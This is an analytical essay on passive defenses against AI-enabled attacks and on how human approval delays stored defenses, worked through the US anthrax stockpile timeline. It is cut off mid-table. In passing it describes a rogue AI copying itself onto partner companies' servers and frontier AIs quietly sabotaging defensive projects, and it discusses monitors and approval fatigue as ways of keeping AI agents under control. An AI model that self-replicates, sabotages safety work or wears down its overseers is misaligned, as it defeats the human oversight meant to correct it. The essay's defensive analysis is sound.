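# Real-Time Decisions in Passive Defenses Against AI-Enabled Attacks

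## What passive defense means and why it may still need decisions during an attack

The Strategic National Stockpile is the United States government's reserve of medicines and medical supplies for emergencies that exhaust state and local supplies. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps its antibiotics in warehouses at undisclosed locations. According to HHS's *Strategic National Stockpile (SNS)*, a public guide to the program, the supplies can reach any place in the country in under 12 hours, counted from "a federal decision to deploy" rather than from the start of an anthrax attack. A governor or senior health official normally has to request them first, and Kuiken and Gottron (2023), in *The Strategic National Stockpile*, a briefing for Congress, write that the health secretary has discretion over their release. The stored antibiotics therefore can't protect anyone until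 HHS decides to send them.

Those antibiotics are a passive defense, which is protection that people prepare before an attack and that works by reducing harm, not by finding or striking the attacker. *Passive air missile defence*, from the NATO-affiliated center IAMD COE, defines the military term as measures that protect people and installations to minimize the effects of air and missile attacks. The word "passive" fits a concrete shelter with people already inside, where there is little left to do once the attack starts, but the warehouse still requires people to act during the attack.

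Nuclear engineers faced the same ambiguity decades ago. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991) defines a passive component as one that needs no external input to operate, but it allows a passive system to use a few active parts to start. For example, a valve may open, after which natural convection carries the heat away. The glossary's appendix adds that any safety device that has to change state needs a signal to start it, power to make the change, and a means of continuing afterwards. The stockpile has its own means of continuing (drugs, containers, trucks), but an official has to give the starting signal. European regulators later kept the loose definition deliberately. WENRA's *Regulatory Aspects of Passive Systems* (2018) covers both a gas-cooled reactor that sheds heat with no moving parts and a water-cooled one whose emergency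 cooling starts only when a valve opens.

Suppose an arsonist sets fire to an apartment building. The brick wall between two apartments is standing protection, a passive defense that is already working when the attack begins. A running air filter or existing immunity does the same against germs. The fire extinguisher in the hallway is a stored defense, which does nothing until a person or a device activates it. A tenant's choice to use it is a real-time decision, meaning a choice that someone makes after an attack begins and without which the defense does not take effect. Response time runs from the lighting of the match until the foam hits the fire, so it includes the minutes before anyone smells smoke and the run down the hallway. If the house rules require the tenant to phone the caretaker first, and the call takes two minutes, those two minutes are oversight latency, the part of the response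 time that exists only because a human must review or approve the action.

People can move a stored defense closer to where they will need it without turning it into standing protection. Nerve agents kill too fast for a 12-hour delivery, so the stockpile program also maintains 1,960 containers of antidote in more than 1,340 places, most of them hospitals and fire stations. HHS says over 90 percent of the population is within an hour of one. Someone still has to open the container, though a local responder can do it.

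### Why a defense that does not race is attractive

People who worry about AI are interested in passive defense largely because of a fear about speed. They imagine a rogue AI, meaning one outside human control, against a defender AI that protects others under human direction and within the law. Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, think the rogue has more freedom to act. It can copy itself onto any server it breaks into and hire people with stolen money, while the defender has to follow its owners' wishes and the law. But they also think the defender has assets of its own, such as public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities, and they are unsure which side has the advantage overall.

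A defender that waits for approval gives its opponent time to act. How much the opponent can do in that time depends on how fast each side works, and the figures in circulation for AI speed come from fiction. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, has AI copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. When a state asks for supplies from the Strategic National Stockpile, officials generally hold a conference call within 15 minutes, according to *Requesting SNS Assets*, a page by ASPR, the HHS agency that runs the reserve. At the scenario's speed, an AI could do 25 days of human thinking in those 15 minutes. The comparison somewhat overstates the danger, since faster thinking doesn't make bacteria divide faster. But it shows why requiring human approval looks like a handicap, and why an air filter that is already running and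 needs no approval looks like a way to avoid it.

In the happy ending that Otto and SammyDMartin sketch, the defense still depends on people acting during the attack. In their worked example, a logistics AI with a hidden aim starts copying itself into partner companies' systems. Monitoring tools detect odd traffic, a crisis center works out what it means, and human operators cut the AI's servers off from the network and push emergency patches before it can consolidate its hold. The example doesn't include how long any of these steps take, so readers can't tell whether the operators would have had enough time.

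### Buterin's armor and Kokotajlo's doubts

Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the blockchain platform Ethereum, wants much more of the protection to be in place before an attack. He had already discussed this program, called "defensive acceleration", in an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours. In July 2025 he used it to criticize the ending of *AI 2027*, in which an AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, waits until nearly everyone carries them, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) argues that the attacker's powers grow enormously in the scenario while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are.

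His list of countermeasures begins with cleaner air, through filters, ventilation and UVC, a short-wave ultraviolet light that inactivates germs. It also includes passive testing, with devices that tell people within hours that they have an infection and sensors that detect previously unknown viral sequences. Ordinary PCR tests cannot detect these because they amplify only known sequences. He also lists ways to strengthen the immune system. He roughly estimates that better air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, prompt quarantine by 3, and a modest boost to the respiratory immune system by 1.5. If the effects do not overlap, together they would cut transmission by a factor of 18. He thinks that would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles, for which textbooks commonly give a figure of 12 to 18 new infections per case in a population without immunity.

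Buterin offers these numbers as guesses. The factor of 3 comes from infected people learning of their infection and then staying home, a real-time decision that millions of people would have to make. Without it, the combined reduction falls to a factor of 6, and each person with measles would still infect two or three others. So on Buterin's figures, a good part of the protection depends on what people do after the attack begins.

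He argues that such measures could deter a biological attack, though he does not claim they would win a biological war. An AI that already holds a comfortable position has a reason not to attack if the attack will probably fail at least in part. He says this requires that local authorities, human or AI, run physical security and not be controlled by the attacker. The attacker must also be unable to hack all their defenses at once, and must not control the flow of information so thoroughly that nobody bothers to defend themselves. He wants to "armor the sheep" instead of hunting down all the wolves, partly because a powerful AI could seize a centralized system for hunting wolves and use it for attack.

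Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay with comments the next day, in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He agrees that armor is preferable where there is a choice, but says that sometimes there isn't one. Societies deal with murder by hunting murderers, for example, because dressing everyone in body armor would not be feasible. He wants to settle such questions case by case. For superintelligence, he thinks the best strategy is to make sure that the most powerful AIs at any given time are aligned, meaning they really have the aims and values people want them to have.

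His other reply goes deeper, I think it is fair to say, than the one about murderers.

It raises the question of who would build the passive defenses. In his scenario, two companies' AIs do nearly all the development by 2028, and they would neglect or sabotage any defense that might stop them. He fears that even well-meaning AIs would lose if they were six months behind. Even defenses that work would not decide the war, since a French power grid that resists every hack does not stop an army of robots.

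In the comments, Tom Davidson replied that a six-month lag seems tolerable because physical infrastructure takes years to roll out. He also proposed testing for sabotage by having a company's staff ask their AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and compare its answers with a list from human experts. A glaring omission would be evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo doubted that staff would ever agree on what an omission meant, since the AI could work hard on showy projects and skip the few that mattered. Lukas Finnveden objected that a whole company insisting on the work would be hard to put off with excuses. Kokotajlo agreed and said he had been picturing leaders who trust their AI.

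That concession suggests that much of the disagreement is about who would build the defenses. Buterin's program has reliable builders if several comparable AIs answer to different owners, some of them suspicious, but not if one or two trusted and deceptive systems do all the building. Either way, the two men argue mostly about what exists before the attack. Even if Buterin gets everything he asks for, a separate problem is that some of the defenses will be in a warehouse when an attack begins.

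### The objection in four premises

The difficulty can take the form of an argument:

1. Many passive defenses are stored defenses.
2. A stored defense does nothing until someone or something activates it during the attack.
3. Activating it needs human judgment.
4. That judgment takes time, and an attacker can use the time.

If all four hold for a defense, the people in charge of it are still in a race with the attacker, no matter how early they built it.

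One way to test whether "many" passive defenses are stored is to take a particular attack and estimate how much of the harm reduction would still happen if nobody did anything during the attack. The smaller that share, the stronger the support for the premise. This is a better test than counting defenses, because one warehouse may matter more or less than a million filters.

A stored defense must by definition be activated, but whether that has to happen during an attack is an open question. HHS accepts requests for stockpile supplies before an event, for instance on intelligence of an impending attack, and vaccinating a population ahead of time turns a stored defense into a standing one. Cases in which officials received early warning and acted on it would weaken the premise that activation has to happen during an attack, while cases in which the first warning was a hospital filling up would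 support it.

The case for human judgment is strongest when warnings are unclear. *Strategic National Stockpile (SNS)*, an archived federal page, describes subtle signs, such as unusual patterns of illness, as a more likely basis for releasing supplies than an overt attack. Officials then have to confirm what the threat is, and ASPR also weighs local supplies and competing requests from elsewhere. Mistakes can also be dangerous. WENRA warns that accidentally activating a passive reactor feature can depressurize the primary cooling circuit or breach containment. The case for human judgment would be weaker if an automatic trigger, a device or rule that activates a defense when a measured value crosses a preset limit, had a long record of few false alarms and few misses. That record would need to include deliberate attacks, because an opponent who knows the limit can stay just under it or cross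 it on purpose.

The time that judgment takes should be compared with the harm window, which is the time after an attack begins during which the defense can still prevent most of the harm. Suppose officials settled a stockpile request within 15 minutes and the delivery then took 12 hours. Approval would account for about 2 percent of the total, and abolishing it would save few lives unless the window closed during the 15 minutes saved. Records showing that delivery or laboratory work took nearly all the time would count against the premise, and records of damage spreading while an order awaited a signature would support it. Standing protection can also change the comparison by widening the window. The IAEA glossary uses the term "grace period" for the reactor version of this, during which a plant stays safe without anyone having to act.

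## How detection, decision and delivery share the available time

The Institute of Medicine's *Prepositioning Antibiotics for Anthrax* (2012) divides the time between an anthrax attack and the first dose of antibiotics into three stages: detecting the attack, deciding to hand out the drugs, and getting them to people. All three should be finished before the earliest symptoms appear, about four days after the attack, so each hour used for detection or decision leaves one less for distribution.

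The same division works for any stored defense. Detection runs from the start of the attack to a credible warning, decision from the warning to an authorized order, and delivery from the order until the defense takes effect:

response time = detection + decision + delivery

The defense works if this sum is shorter than the harm window. The sum can slightly overstate the time needed, because stages can overlap. If a warehouse crew loads the trucks while officials are still deciding, the loading adds no time.

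Decision time includes analyzing the warning, finding someone with authority to act, and getting that person's approval. The analysis can take a long time even if nobody hesitates. BioWatch, the federal network of air samplers, can detect genetic material from a dangerous germ on a filter, but that doesn't establish that an attack happened or that the germs were alive. Officials might then look at how many filters tested positive and where, at intelligence, and at reports of sick people or animals. The Institute of Medicine committee thought it difficult to predict how long this would take. It named politics and coordination between agencies as possible causes of delay, but the decision process was not part of its assignment. Its timeline therefore gives hours for detection and delivery but not for the decision between them.

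Oversight latency is only part of the decision time. It includes the time spent finding the right official, waiting for a reply and writing a briefing that only a human needs. A fully automatic system would still have to work out whether the filter result means anything, and it might have to wait for the same laboratory. Attributing the whole decision time to human oversight therefore overstates how much time automation could save.

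### How much faster a defense gets without approval

If human oversight accounts for a share s of response time, removing it leaves 1 − s of the original time, so the response becomes at most 1/(1 − s) times as fast. That is 1.11 times as fast for s = 0.1, 2 times for s = 0.5, and 10 times for s = 0.9. The gain will be smaller if whatever replaces the human also takes time.

Computer engineers call this bound Amdahl's law, which limits how much extra processors can speed up a job when part of it must run in sequence. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to people working with AI agents. If the human part of a job can't run in parallel, no number of agents can speed the job up by more than 1 divided by the human share.

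For a defense, this means that the share s grows as everything else gets faster. Suppose, for illustration, that a response takes ten hours, one of them spent on approval. Abolishing approval would make the response 1.11 times as fast, which hardly seems worth the risk. But if engineers speed up the other nine hours tenfold, to 54 minutes, approval takes up more than half of the total, and abolishing it would make the response about twice as fast. Improving a defense's sensors and trucks could therefore make human oversight a problem where it isn't one today.

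Whether a gain is worth having still depends on the harm window. If the window in the example is nine and a half hours, even the small reduction from ten hours to nine lets the defense act in time.

### What an hour of delay costs

Most defenses lose their value gradually, so it helps to know how quickly the harm grows. Suppose it doubles every d hours, as it roughly does while a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) still has plenty of machines to infect. A delay of D hours then multiplies the harm by 2^(D/d). The doubling times here are illustrations, not measurements of any attack:

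| Harm doubles every | 15-minute delay | 1-hour delay | 12-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2.8 times | 64 times | 4.7 × 10^21 times |
| 1 hour | 1.19 times | 2 times | 4,096 times |
| 1 day | 1.01 times | 1.03 times | 1.41 times |
| 3 days | 1.002 times | 1.01 times | 1.12 times |

An hour spent on approval multiplies the harm by 64 if the harm doubles every ten minutes, but increases it by only about 1 percent if it doubles every three days. In this model, an hour saved in the laboratory or in transit prevents as much harm as an hour saved on approval, and it doesn't take away anyone's chance to catch a mistake.

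The formula fails for a 12-hour delay and a ten-minute doubling time, because there aren't 4.7 × 10^21 machines to infect. Exponential growth lasts only while new victims are plentiful and people don't change their behavior in response. After that, growth levels off, and further delay makes little difference because most of the damage has already happened.

Some harms don't grow this way. Inhaled anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so the number of people at risk is roughly fixed once the cloud has passed. The Institute of Medicine summarizes a model by Hupert and colleagues in which each day's delay in starting antibiotics, beyond the second day, adds 5.2 to 6.5 percent to hospitalizations among the exposed. Each extra day needed to finish distributing the antibiotics adds 2.4 to 2.9 percent. This difference is roughly what one would expect, because starting a day late delays everyone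 by a full day, while taking a day longer to finish delays the average person by about half a day.

Other harms arrive all at once. If an intruder needs 40 minutes to take control of a dam's gates (again an illustration), cutting the connection after 39 minutes prevents the harm entirely, but waiting until 41 minutes may be too late to prevent any of it. The doubling formula doesn't apply in such cases because the harm window is a real deadline.

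### When to act on an uncertain alarm

So far the attack has been real. Officials usually don't know that, and activating a defense for nothing can be expensive. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, B the net loss that activation averts if it is, and C the cost of a false activation. Activation gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. On average it is worth doing when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

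p > C/(B + C)

Doctors face the same choice when deciding whether to treat an unconfirmed disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits the medical formula to Pauker and Kassirer and writes it as 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of treating a patient who doesn't have the disease. It is the same expression with H in place of C.

In a hypothetical case where activation would avert a $99 million loss and a false activation would cost $1 million, activation is justified once the probability of an attack reaches 1 percent. If activation would avert only $4 million, the threshold is 20 percent. The loss that activation can avert shrinks as the attack continues, so the threshold rises. By the end of the harm window, activation may avert so little that even near-certainty of an attack wouldn't justify it.

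For most alerts, the probability of a real attack is far below even a low threshold. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large security operations center, an office where analysts watch an organization's networks for intruders. Only about 0.01 percent of its daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At that rate, activating a defense on an average alert would be worthwhile only if B were at least about 10,000 times as large as C.

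Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms, because harmless events greatly outnumber attacks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless actions, producing 10,000 false alarms per million such actions. If, for illustration, there were also 100 attacks and the monitor caught 99 of them, only about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

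Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that doctors sometimes misuse the formula by defining a disease as the event that treatment should prevent, such as a new blood clot, and so count the clot in both the probability and the benefit. Defenders could make the same mistake if they call something an attack only when it would do great damage. When they know that an intruder is inside but not what the intruder will do, they can adapt the paper's remedy. They should set the probability of intrusion to 1, multiply the damage expected without the defense by the share that the defense would prevent, and activate the defense if the result exceeds the harm of activating it.

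The same paper allows for patients weighing the harms of treatment and disease unequally. An official might likewise weigh a dollar of damage from a mistaken order three times as heavily as a dollar from an attacker. With B at $4 million and C at $1 million, that would raise the official's threshold from 20 to 43 percent. Some of the delay that officials attribute to a lack of evidence may come from fear of blame, and clear rules on who is responsible for a false activation would reduce that delay more than better sensors would.

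### When waiting for better evidence pays

Officials can also put off the choice until they know more. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two probability thresholds for when a doctor should do this. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat at once if it is above the upper one, and run a test only if it is between them.

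A test is useful only if its result could change the decision. A book from the National Academies Press gives the example of an exercise test after which the probability of disease is 0.98 if the result is abnormal and 0.76 if it is normal. A doctor who would treat the patient at either probability doesn't need the test.

During an attack, the main drawback of a test is likely to be the delay. Let L be the extra loss if a real attack continues while officials wait, and suppose for simplicity that the test is always right and has no other drawback. Compared with activating at once, waiting loses L with probability p and saves C with probability 1 − p, so waiting is better when p is below C/(C + L).

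If B is $90 million and C is $10 million (both invented figures), officials without a test should act when the probability of attack is above 10 percent. If a test takes an hour and that hour costs $2 million, they should wait for the result unless they are already more than 83 percent sure. If the hour costs the whole $90 million, the cutoff drops back to 10 percent and waiting no longer has any advantage. Tests that are sometimes wrong are worth less, so in practice waiting is the better choice over a narrower range of probabilities. Officials can sometimes avoid choosing between waiting and full action by taking a small step with a low C, such as isolating one server, while they check the rest.

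Human approval is a test of this kind. It can be worth the delay if the reviewer sometimes refuses and is usually right to do so. An approver who signs everything adds the delay L without preventing any mistaken responses. The same careful reviewer can be worth waiting for in a slow epidemic but not when a worm's infections double every ten minutes.

### Queues of alarms

*From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security work, puts the median organization at roughly 100 network security alerts a day and the largest near 1,000, though it also cites reports of well over 10,000. Alerts that need a human have to wait in a queue.

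Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard result from queueing theory for the average wait before a review begins:

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × variability × average review time

Here ρ is the share of the reviewers' capacity that the incoming work uses. The variability factor is 0.5 if every review takes equally long and 1 if the standard deviation of review times equals their average. It rises further if a few cases take very long.

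In an illustrative case, a single desk is staffed around the clock, a review takes six minutes on average, and the variability factor is 1. At 120 alarms a day, the desk is busy half the time and an alarm waits six minutes on average. At 216 a day, the desk is busy 90 percent of the time and the average wait is 54 minutes. When the desk is busy 99 percent of the time, the average wait is almost ten hours, and from 240 alarms a day the backlog grows without limit. Reviews still take six minutes on average, so at the higher loads a manager who timed only the reviews would miss nearly all of the oversight latency.

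The formula assumes that alarms arrive at random around a steady rate. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026), which studies alerts from intrusion detection systems, argues that the worst failures come from sudden surges, not the usual volume. An attacker who can easily set off false alarms could presumably cause such a surge just before the real attack.

In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, it is rational for reviewers to shorten the queue by checking less, because time spent on one case delays all the others. As reviewers get busier, a case has to be riskier before they check it, and they spend less time on each case they check. The model is about AI-drafted work such as code and legal files, but people reviewing alarms are under similar pressure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a less deliberate version, in which repeated requests for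 approval wear people down until they approve by reflex. In both cases the logs would show fast approvals, which could be mistaken for good performance.

Hiring more reviewers shortens the queue but doesn't stop them from making mistakes. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) simulated analysts who confirm 90 percent of real attacks and 5 percent of false alarms. When the analysts reviewed all of the alerts instead of 12 percent, the share of harmless events that led to action fell from 12.6 to 0.7 percent. But the share of attacks that led to action also fell, from 97.1 to 88.5 percent, because the analysts could now mistakenly dismiss any of them.

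In the simulation, 2 percent of events are attacks. On those figures, and ignoring delay and analysts' wages, full review is better unless acting on a real attack prevents more than about 68 times the harm a false activation causes. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the system acts automatically on any alert nobody has reviewed. If unreviewed alerts waited in a queue instead, adding analysts would catch more attacks rather than fewer.

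Having humans review only selected cases may help more than having them review everything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports one comparison, at one setting, in which selective review caught about 15 percent more misbehavior than blanket review at the same false alarm rate. The size of the gain may not carry over to other systems.

Under *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, designers compare the expected wait for a review with the time during which people can still undo an action. If the wait is too long, the system refuses the action by default. That is sensible when an agent is trying to make a payment. For a stored defense, it means the defense stays off during the attack, so its owners have to weigh B against C before they decide what should happen when nobody answers.

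## Releasing medical stockpiles

If someone released anthrax spores over an American city, the people exposed would need to start taking antibiotics within about four days. Even if the Strategic National Stockpile held plenty of the right antibiotics, all unexpired, officials at three levels of government would have to make decisions before anyone could take them. The federal approval gets most of the attention, though it may be one of the quicker steps.

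### From the warning to the patient

The warning may come from a BioWatch air sampler or from a doctor who recognizes the disease. Local officials judge whether the warning is real and whether their own supplies will last. If the supplies won't last, they turn to the state, and the governor, the governor's designee or a senior health official asks for federal help. Two federal operations centers take these requests 24 hours a day, and nobody has to declare a disaster first. HHS wants states to ask for a capability instead of a particular product, so that federal staff can pick whatever will arrive soonest.

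A group of federal officials then reviews the request. The group may include staff from ASPR, the stockpile and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress. The officials look at what the state has left, what is on sale commercially and what the stockpile holds, and they can grant all, part or none of the request. The health secretary makes the final decision. Kuiken and Gottron note that the secretary can also position supplies before an event of national security significance, so that this step doesn't have to happen during the emergency.

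Once HHS gives the order, ASPR can send a push package, a set of pre-packed containers for use when the disease is still unknown. ASPR sends the whole package, even if some of it isn't needed, to avoid spending time choosing the contents. But push packages make up less than 5 percent of the stockpile, and an Institute of Medicine committee thought they were unlikely to contain everyone's first doses. The supplies that vendors store for the government take 24 to 36 hours to arrive, and the committee knew of no large exercise that had tested that part of the system.

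The trucks drive to a warehouse, sometimes an aircraft hangar, that the state has chosen and runs. State staff divide the load among dispensing sites, where local health workers hand out the pills. Finally, patients decide whether to follow the treatment, which is demanding for anthrax. The CDC advice that the Institute of Medicine cites is 60 days of antibiotics plus three doses of vaccine.

ASPR has run the stockpile since HHS moved it from CDC in 2018. ASPR still ran it in September 2026, when it published *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026), and ASPR's *HHS Seeks Experts to Help Strengthen the Nation’s Health Preparedness* (2026) still presents the agency as part of HHS. After an executive order of March 2025, the agency began helping states, tribes and territories build their own stocks under a program that ASPR's *Jurisdictional Stockpile Program* describes. ASPR now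 wants these local stocks to be the first source of commercially available products. The federal stockpile would supply specialized products and step in when an emergency exhausts the local stocks.

For anthrax, the new policy could mean that the first hours of a response no longer depend on a federal decision. Ciprofloxacin, one of the two standard drugs, is an ordinary commercial antibiotic, so a state with its own supply could start handing it out without asking the federal government. It is unclear how many states will have such a supply. ASPR acknowledges that states get no dedicated federal money for it, and its example of what they already store is protective equipment.

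### How long officials have to decide

CDC's Cities Readiness Initiative, a program for mass dispensing in large cities, aims for health departments to be able to finish giving out the first antibiotics within 48 hours of deciding to dispense them. Like HHS's promise to deliver within 12 hours of a federal decision, this target is measured from the decision, not from the attack. If officials make both decisions at the same moment, a delivery that takes the full 12 hours leaves 36 hours to process the supplies at the warehouse, truck them out and give them to people waiting in line. A city could meet both targets and still be too late. If officials took three days to notice the attack and decide to dispense antibiotics, and dispensing took the full 48 hours, the city would finish at the end of the fifth day.

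The Institute of Medicine put the shortest likely incubation period, from breathing in the spores to the first symptoms, at 96 hours. It estimated that BioWatch needs 10 to 34 hours to detect a release. The range is wide because staff collect the filters once a day, so a filter may stay in place for up to 24 hours after the spores reach it. Fetching it and running the first laboratory screening take up to 10 hours more. Subtracting detection and 48 hours of dispensing from the incubation period gives the time left for a decision:

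96 − 34 − 48 = 14 hours with the slowest detection

96 − 10 − 48 = 38 hours with the fastest

A confirmatory test takes another two hours. The same subtraction works for other kinds of warning:

| Warning | Hours after the release | Hours left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Air filter, first screening | 10 to 34 | 38 to 14 |
| Air filter, with confirmatory test | 12 to 36 | 36 to 12 |
| First skin infections | 24 to 72 | 24 to none |
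| First patients with inhaled anthrax | 96 or more | none |

The table includes skin infections because airborne spores can also infect the skin, causing symptoms after one to three days. The figures assume that a doctor recognizes the first case immediately. The committee thought a few early cases might well puzzle doctors, but that many similar sores in emergency rooms would raise suspicion.

Officials with a positive filter wouldn't know whether they had 38 hours or 14 to decide, because the filter collects air for a day and doesn't show when during that day the spores arrived. A careful official would have to plan for the shorter time. The committee hoped for automated sensors, known as Generation 3, that would detect a release within four to six hours, leaving 42 to 44 hours for the decision. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs BioWatch, canceled the purchase of these sensors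 in 2014 and kept using filters that people collect by hand.

If officials used all the time they had, the decision would take 15 to 40 percent of the 96 hours. Even an instant decision would then make the response only about 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast. Federal approval would probably take a much smaller share, since officials generally hold a conference call within 15 minutes of a state's request. Most of the decision time would go to working out what had happened.

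The 96-hour figure is based on limited evidence. In 2001, when someone sent anthrax through the US mail, 11 people developed the inhaled form, and nine of them fell ill four to eight days after exposure, or possibly later. In 1979, spores apparently escaped from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk. In the cases confirmed by autopsy, symptoms began 5 to 40 days after the presumed release. According to some accounts, three other victims fell ill after two or three days, but no laboratory evidence confirmed that they had anthrax. Planning documents commonly used two days, which the committee traced in part to studies of volunteers with other diseases, Q fever and tularemia.

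If the minimum incubation period were two days, 48 hours of dispensing would use all of it, even if detection and decision took no time. But only the first people to fall ill would do so that soon. In one analysis of the Sverdlovsk deaths, the median incubation period was 11 days. A city that finished dispensing half a day late would therefore fail to protect some exposed people but could still protect most.

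### What a positive filter leaves open

A positive filter is officially called a "BioWatch Actionable Result," but it is not proof of an attack. The genetic material on it could come from dead bacteria, or from anthrax that occurs naturally in the soil of some regions.

Officials can check some things immediately, such as how many filters are positive and where they are. Several positives along the path of the wind would be harder to explain away than one. Officials can also ask police and intelligence agencies about threats and veterinarians about sick animals. A laboratory has to grow the spores to find out whether they are alive and which antibiotics work against them. The antibiotic tests are likely to take more than two days, longer than even the most generous allowance for the decision, so officials would have to choose a drug before they knew whether it worked on the strain.

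How long officials should keep checking depends on how much harm the delay would do. The Institute of Medicine found no human or animal evidence that antibiotics have to start early in the incubation period to prevent the disease. If an early start is indeed unnecessary, an hour of checking does almost no harm as long as dispensing still finishes before people fall ill, and it would be a mistake to medicate a city without waiting two hours for the confirmatory test. Officials would also want to keep some of the spare time in reserve for problems such as truck breakdowns. After the spare time runs out, each further hour of delay can lead to more deaths.

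Officials can start moving supplies while they check whether an alarm is real. Sending a push package costs little compared with putting a whole city on antibiotics, so HHS could order the trucks to leave after the first positive result and wait for better evidence before deciding whether to dispense. If the alarm was false, the trucks could turn back. Sending them early would cut up to 12 hours of transport from the period after the decision to dispense, which is nearly as much time as officials have for the whole decision in the worst case.

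### What a day's delay costs

The model by Hupert and colleagues (2009) gives more reason for concern about delay. A campaign that starts two days after exposure and meets CDC's goal protects 86 to 87 percent of exposed people from illness in the model. Starting a day later leads to about twice as many additional hospitalizations as taking a day longer to finish the campaign, which is a good argument for spending money on detection and on rehearsing the decision.

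A campaign that starts at hour 48 and takes 48 hours would just meet the committee's deadline of hour 96, yet the model predicts that 13 to 14 percent of the exposed people would still fall ill. Presumably, some of them in the model fall ill sooner, don't take their pills, or take them without success. Models of this kind rely mainly on data from Sverdlovsk. The Soviet secret police confiscated the medical records there, and estimates of the amount released range from a few milligrams to 10 kilograms.

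The 2001 attacks seem to point the other way. Two letters went through the Brentwood postal facility in Washington on October 12. Four workers fell ill on October 16, but the building stayed open until October 21, and the other workers, more than 2,000 of them, went nine days without antibiotics. None of them is known to have developed the disease. Much the same happened at two other sites, according to the Institute of Medicine:

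| Site | People potentially exposed | Inhaled anthrax before antibiotics | Days from exposure to antibiotics | Later cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brentwood, Washington | over 2,000 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Hamilton, New Jersey | over 1,000 | 2 | 11 | 0 |
| American Media, Florida | 1,114 | 2 | 13 to 19 | 0 |

The absence of later cases does not establish that antibiotics still work after nine days or more, or that an extra day of deliberation would hardly matter. There was no untreated group for comparison, and nobody knows how many spores each person inhaled. Anyone who was going to fall ill quickly had already done so by the time the pills arrived, and few of the others may have been in danger. Brookmeyer and Blades estimated that antibiotics prevented fewer than 50 cases among more than 4,000 people at the three sites. If the true number was close to zero, the absence of later cases is no evidence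 about how late people can start antibiotics.

The first eight people to fall ill are better evidence of what delay can do. The four at Brentwood had symptoms on the fourth day, so only a response within roughly the 96 hours could have protected them. There is no sign that an order for antibiotics was awaiting approval during those days. According to the committee, nobody had recognized the risk to the postal workers. A faster approval procedure wouldn't have changed that.

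### When states don't know whom to call

Officials may not know whom to ask for supplies in an emergency. GAO asked all 62 health departments that can receive stockpile supplies (those of the 50 states, four large localities, and eight territories and associated island states) about their experience between 2019 and early 2023, and all replied. Fifteen had not known whom to contact for supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, mainly because the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had taken over the response from HHS, so the procedure in the states' plans no longer applied.

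During the mpox outbreak that began in 2022, requests went through CDC and ASPR, but the confusion was worse. Of the 60 departments that answered a question about this, 23 had not known whom to contact. One listed six email addresses it had been told to use. CDC had a dedicated address because some of the treatments were still investigational, and a CDC team had to confirm that each patient qualified before it placed an order. That check is oversight latency in the strict sense, but a city handing out doxycycline, the other standard anthrax drug, shouldn't need one, since the Food and Drug Administration authorized the drug's emergency use in advance.

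Secrecy caused difficulties too. Stockpile officials don't publish quantities, because an adversary could use them to find weak points. At the start of the pandemic, one health department asked for an item and discovered that it had requested the entire national supply. Ten of the 62 said they didn't understand enough about the contents to plan a response, although 49 said they did. The quantities delivered during the pandemic sometimes differed from those in the emails, and one respondent said unpredictable arrivals made unloading harder.

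Allocation seems to have been easier for the states when they knew the rule in advance. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, ASPR divided most of the scarce supplies by population, as it had in the 2009 influenza pandemic, and the states had trained for that rule. It would work badly after an anthrax attack on three cities, because most of the country would need nothing. Someone would have to decide how much each city got, and the Institute of Medicine didn't know whether the stockpile could supply several places at once for long.

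GAO did not measure how many hours of delay the confusion caused, and a pandemic lasting years is a poor basis for predicting how a four-day emergency would go. An anthrax request might well go better, because the operations centers can be reached by telephone and the only threat-specific guide that stockpile officials had shared was about anthrax. But the main guide to requesting supplies dated from 2014, before ASPR took over. A health department that spent 12 hours finding the right office would have only two hours left of the 14 available after slow detection.

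Cities may also be unable to meet the 48-hour target for dispensing. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine wrote that nobody had demonstrated the stockpile's full capability. It also found that only 7 of the 85 items on CDC's checklist for local plans measured performance. A department could get full marks for having something in its plan or for having held an exercise, even if the exercise went badly.

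Dispensing hasn't obviously improved. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026) found that HHS does not collect information on whether health departments can do what its 15 preparedness standards describe, which includes dispensing medicines. It also found that CDC, which funds health departments' preparations, and ASPR, which funds hospitals' preparations, had no formal way to coordinate the two programs. The agencies had managed them jointly until 2018. If dispensing took 62 hours instead of 48, slow detection would leave no time for a decision.

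### Which decisions disappear when the drugs are closer

The Institute of Medicine distinguishes three ways of storing antibiotics closer to the people who may need them. Forward-deployed stocks are near the places where health workers will hand them out, cached stocks are in those places, and predispensed stocks are with the users themselves. They remove different decisions:

| Stock | Where it is | Decisions it removes | Decisions that remain |
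|---|---|---|---|
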